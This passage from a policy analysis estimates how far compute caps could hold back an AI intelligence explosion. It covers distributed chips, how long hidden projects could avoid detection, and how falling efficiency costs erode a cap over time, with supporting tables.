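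A low limit on how many AI researchers can usefully work in parallel would slow the leading laboratories more than a hidden project. If a project could usefully employ only 10,000 at once, and experiments were not a constraint, a state with enough chips to run 10,000 would progress as fast as a laboratory with enough to run a million. Weak returns to parallel work make an explosion less likely for everyone, but they also make a cap on copies less effective at holding back anyone who exceeds it.

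### Chips at separate sites

Inference is the easiest kind of AI work to spread across sites, because copies of a model need to exchange only text. Small experiments are also easy to spread, because each fits on one site and only the results need to be sent elsewhere.

Large experiments and training runs need far more traffic between chips, so they are much harder to split across sites. This is clear from comparing 330,000 H100e in one data centre with the same number spread over 3,300 sites of 100 each, assuming the chips train at half their rated speed.

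| Size of one training run, in operations | On one site with 100 H100e | In one data centre with 330,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 28 hours | 30 seconds |
| 10²⁴ | 116 days | 50 minutes |
| 10²⁵ | 3 years | 8 hours |
| 10²⁷ | 320 years | 35 days |

The data centre's times for the shorter runs are theoretical minimums, because a run that small could not keep so many chips busy. The scattered project can run 3,300 small experiments a day, about as many as the data centre could, but it can't test an idea at the scale of a modern frontier model at any one site. Linking small clusters for a large run, as Rahman describes, would take more engineering, and monitors could look for the traffic between sites.

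The total capacity of unconnected users is a very poor guide to the risk of an explosion. If 6,250 owners with 16 H100e each (100,000 in all) never communicate, each has to make every discovery alone. By the f^(−λ) rule, an average owner needs 79 times as long as one project with all the chips if λ is 0.5, and 6,250 times as long if λ is 1. Some owners would be luckier or more skilful than others, but not by nearly enough to make up the difference.

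The owners would work more like one project if they shared their results. One could publish a better training method or improved weights, and the others could build on it the next day, as the open-source community already does. Under Trammell's conditions, they would also need to avoid repeating each other's work and agree on which directions to pursue. Volunteers tend to choose what interests them, and many would run the same popular experiment.

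Sharing work makes it harder for chip owners to stay hidden. If they publish openly, regulators may still be unable to find the chips, but they can read the results, see how fast the group is progressing and ask websites to remove the files. If owners share in secret, someone has to recruit them, decide whom to trust and hand out work, and each new member could inform on the rest. A government can simply give orders to its own laboratories. This is a strong reason to worry more about 100,000 chips held by a state than about the same number in private workshops.

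### Time before detection

Secrecy matters only where discovery would lead someone to intervene. A country that never joined the cap can run its data centres openly for as long as it likes, but a smuggler's customer, or a state that has signed an agreement, has to finish before anyone discovers the project.

How long that takes depends on the pace of an open project. The table multiplies the AI Futures Project's figure of 18 months between fully automated coding and superhuman AI by the time ratio for each stock of chips. It also assumes a 15 per cent chance of discovery each year.

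| H100e | Years needed, λ = 0.5 | Chance of staying hidden | Years needed, λ = 1 | Chance of staying hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29,000 | 8 | 26 per cent | 45 | Under 0.1 per cent |
| 100,000 | 4.4 | 49 per cent | 13 | 12 per cent |
| 330,000 | 2.4 | 67 per cent | 4 | 53 per cent |

These are the chances of staying hidden for long enough, and the research could still fail. The estimates of how many years that would take are probably too low, because an open project would gain chips during the 18 months and a hidden one might not. Larger projects also use more power and involve more people, so the risk of discovery should rise with the number of chips. If the project with 330,000 H100e faced a 40 per cent risk of discovery each year, its chance of staying hidden for 2.4 years would be 29 per cent.

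Training new models would add to the wait. Today's frontier models train for months, and a project with fewer chips has to train for longer or build a smaller model. Forethought suggests splitting efficiency gains between shorter training runs and more effective compute. After a thirtyfold gain, for example, a project could finish its next run in a third of the time and still use ten times as much effective compute. Repeating this would keep training time from stopping an explosion, though training time would probably still delay one.

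Detection also has to come early enough to be useful. The Megaspeed orders took 20 months to become public. If a project with 330,000 H100e took as long to discover, it would already be more than two-thirds of the way through the 2.4 years it would need at a λ of 0.5. Most of the improvement in an accelerating process comes near the end, so inspectors who arrived at 20 months might find a model that didn't yet look alarming.

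### The falling cost of reaching a ceiling

A cap that works at first can weaken without anyone breaking it, because of what Calero calls an overhang. While a rule holds AI capabilities at some ceiling, chips and algorithms keep improving, so reaching or exceeding the ceiling becomes cheaper. More actors can afford to do so, and enforcement gets harder. The reward for breaking the rule also grows, because a defector could jump further ahead in one step.

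According to the price-based estimate that Tadepalli uses, the inference compute needed for a fixed score on a test of hard science questions fell by a factor of 3.22 a year (90 per cent interval 1.54 to 6.75), excluding gains from better hardware. Suppose that some dangerous amount of automated research takes 100,000 H100e when a cap begins, and that this requirement falls at the same rate.

| Years after the cap begins | H100e needed at 1.54-fold a year | At 3.22-fold | At 6.75-fold |
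|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 | 65,000 | 31,000 | 15,000 |
| 2 | 42,000 | 9,600 | 2,200 |
| 3 | 27,000 | 3,000 | 330 |
| 5 | 12,000 | 290 | 7 |

At the middle rate, research that once needed a large data centre would fit on a typical order of smuggled chips after five years, and on an unregistered cluster of 16 H100e after seven and a half. Fitting it on the 16 H100e cluster would take 20 years at the lowest rate and less than five at the highest. Very small clusters may not gain this much, because the model still has to fit in their memory. Test scores are also an imperfect guide to research ability, since developers can train a small model to answer exam questions well without making it a good scientist.

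Companies that obey the cap would also benefit from more efficient software. If efficiency rose 3.22-fold a year, a company with a fixed allowance of 87,000 H100e could do as much research after one year as 280,000 H100e could when the cap began. To keep the amount of automated research constant, a regulator would have to cut the allowance by 69 per cent each year.

The cap itself would probably slow this erosion, because the leading companies make many of the efficiency improvements and would have less compute to look for them. If efficiency grew only 1.8-fold a year, half the middle rate on a logarithmic scale, it would be 15 years before the research fit on 16 H100e. Calero adds that a cap lasting several years could reduce demand for chips and so slow hardware improvement, though AI companies are currently so short of chips that demand might stay high.

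Calero sees two ways for governments to deal with a large overhang. They can let capabilities rise gradually, which reduces the reward for defecting, or restrict the research and chip production that make the overhang grow. Restricting research would be very costly and would require governments to control what universities and start-ups may study. Tadepalli is more hopeful about the narrower target of lowering the efficiency returns. At the central estimate, a reduction of about 6 per cent would rule out an explosion in that growth model. But a hidden project would ignore such a rule, and because the interval for the returns runs from 0.45 to 2.52, a regulator couldn't know whether 6 per cent was enough, far too little or unnecessary.
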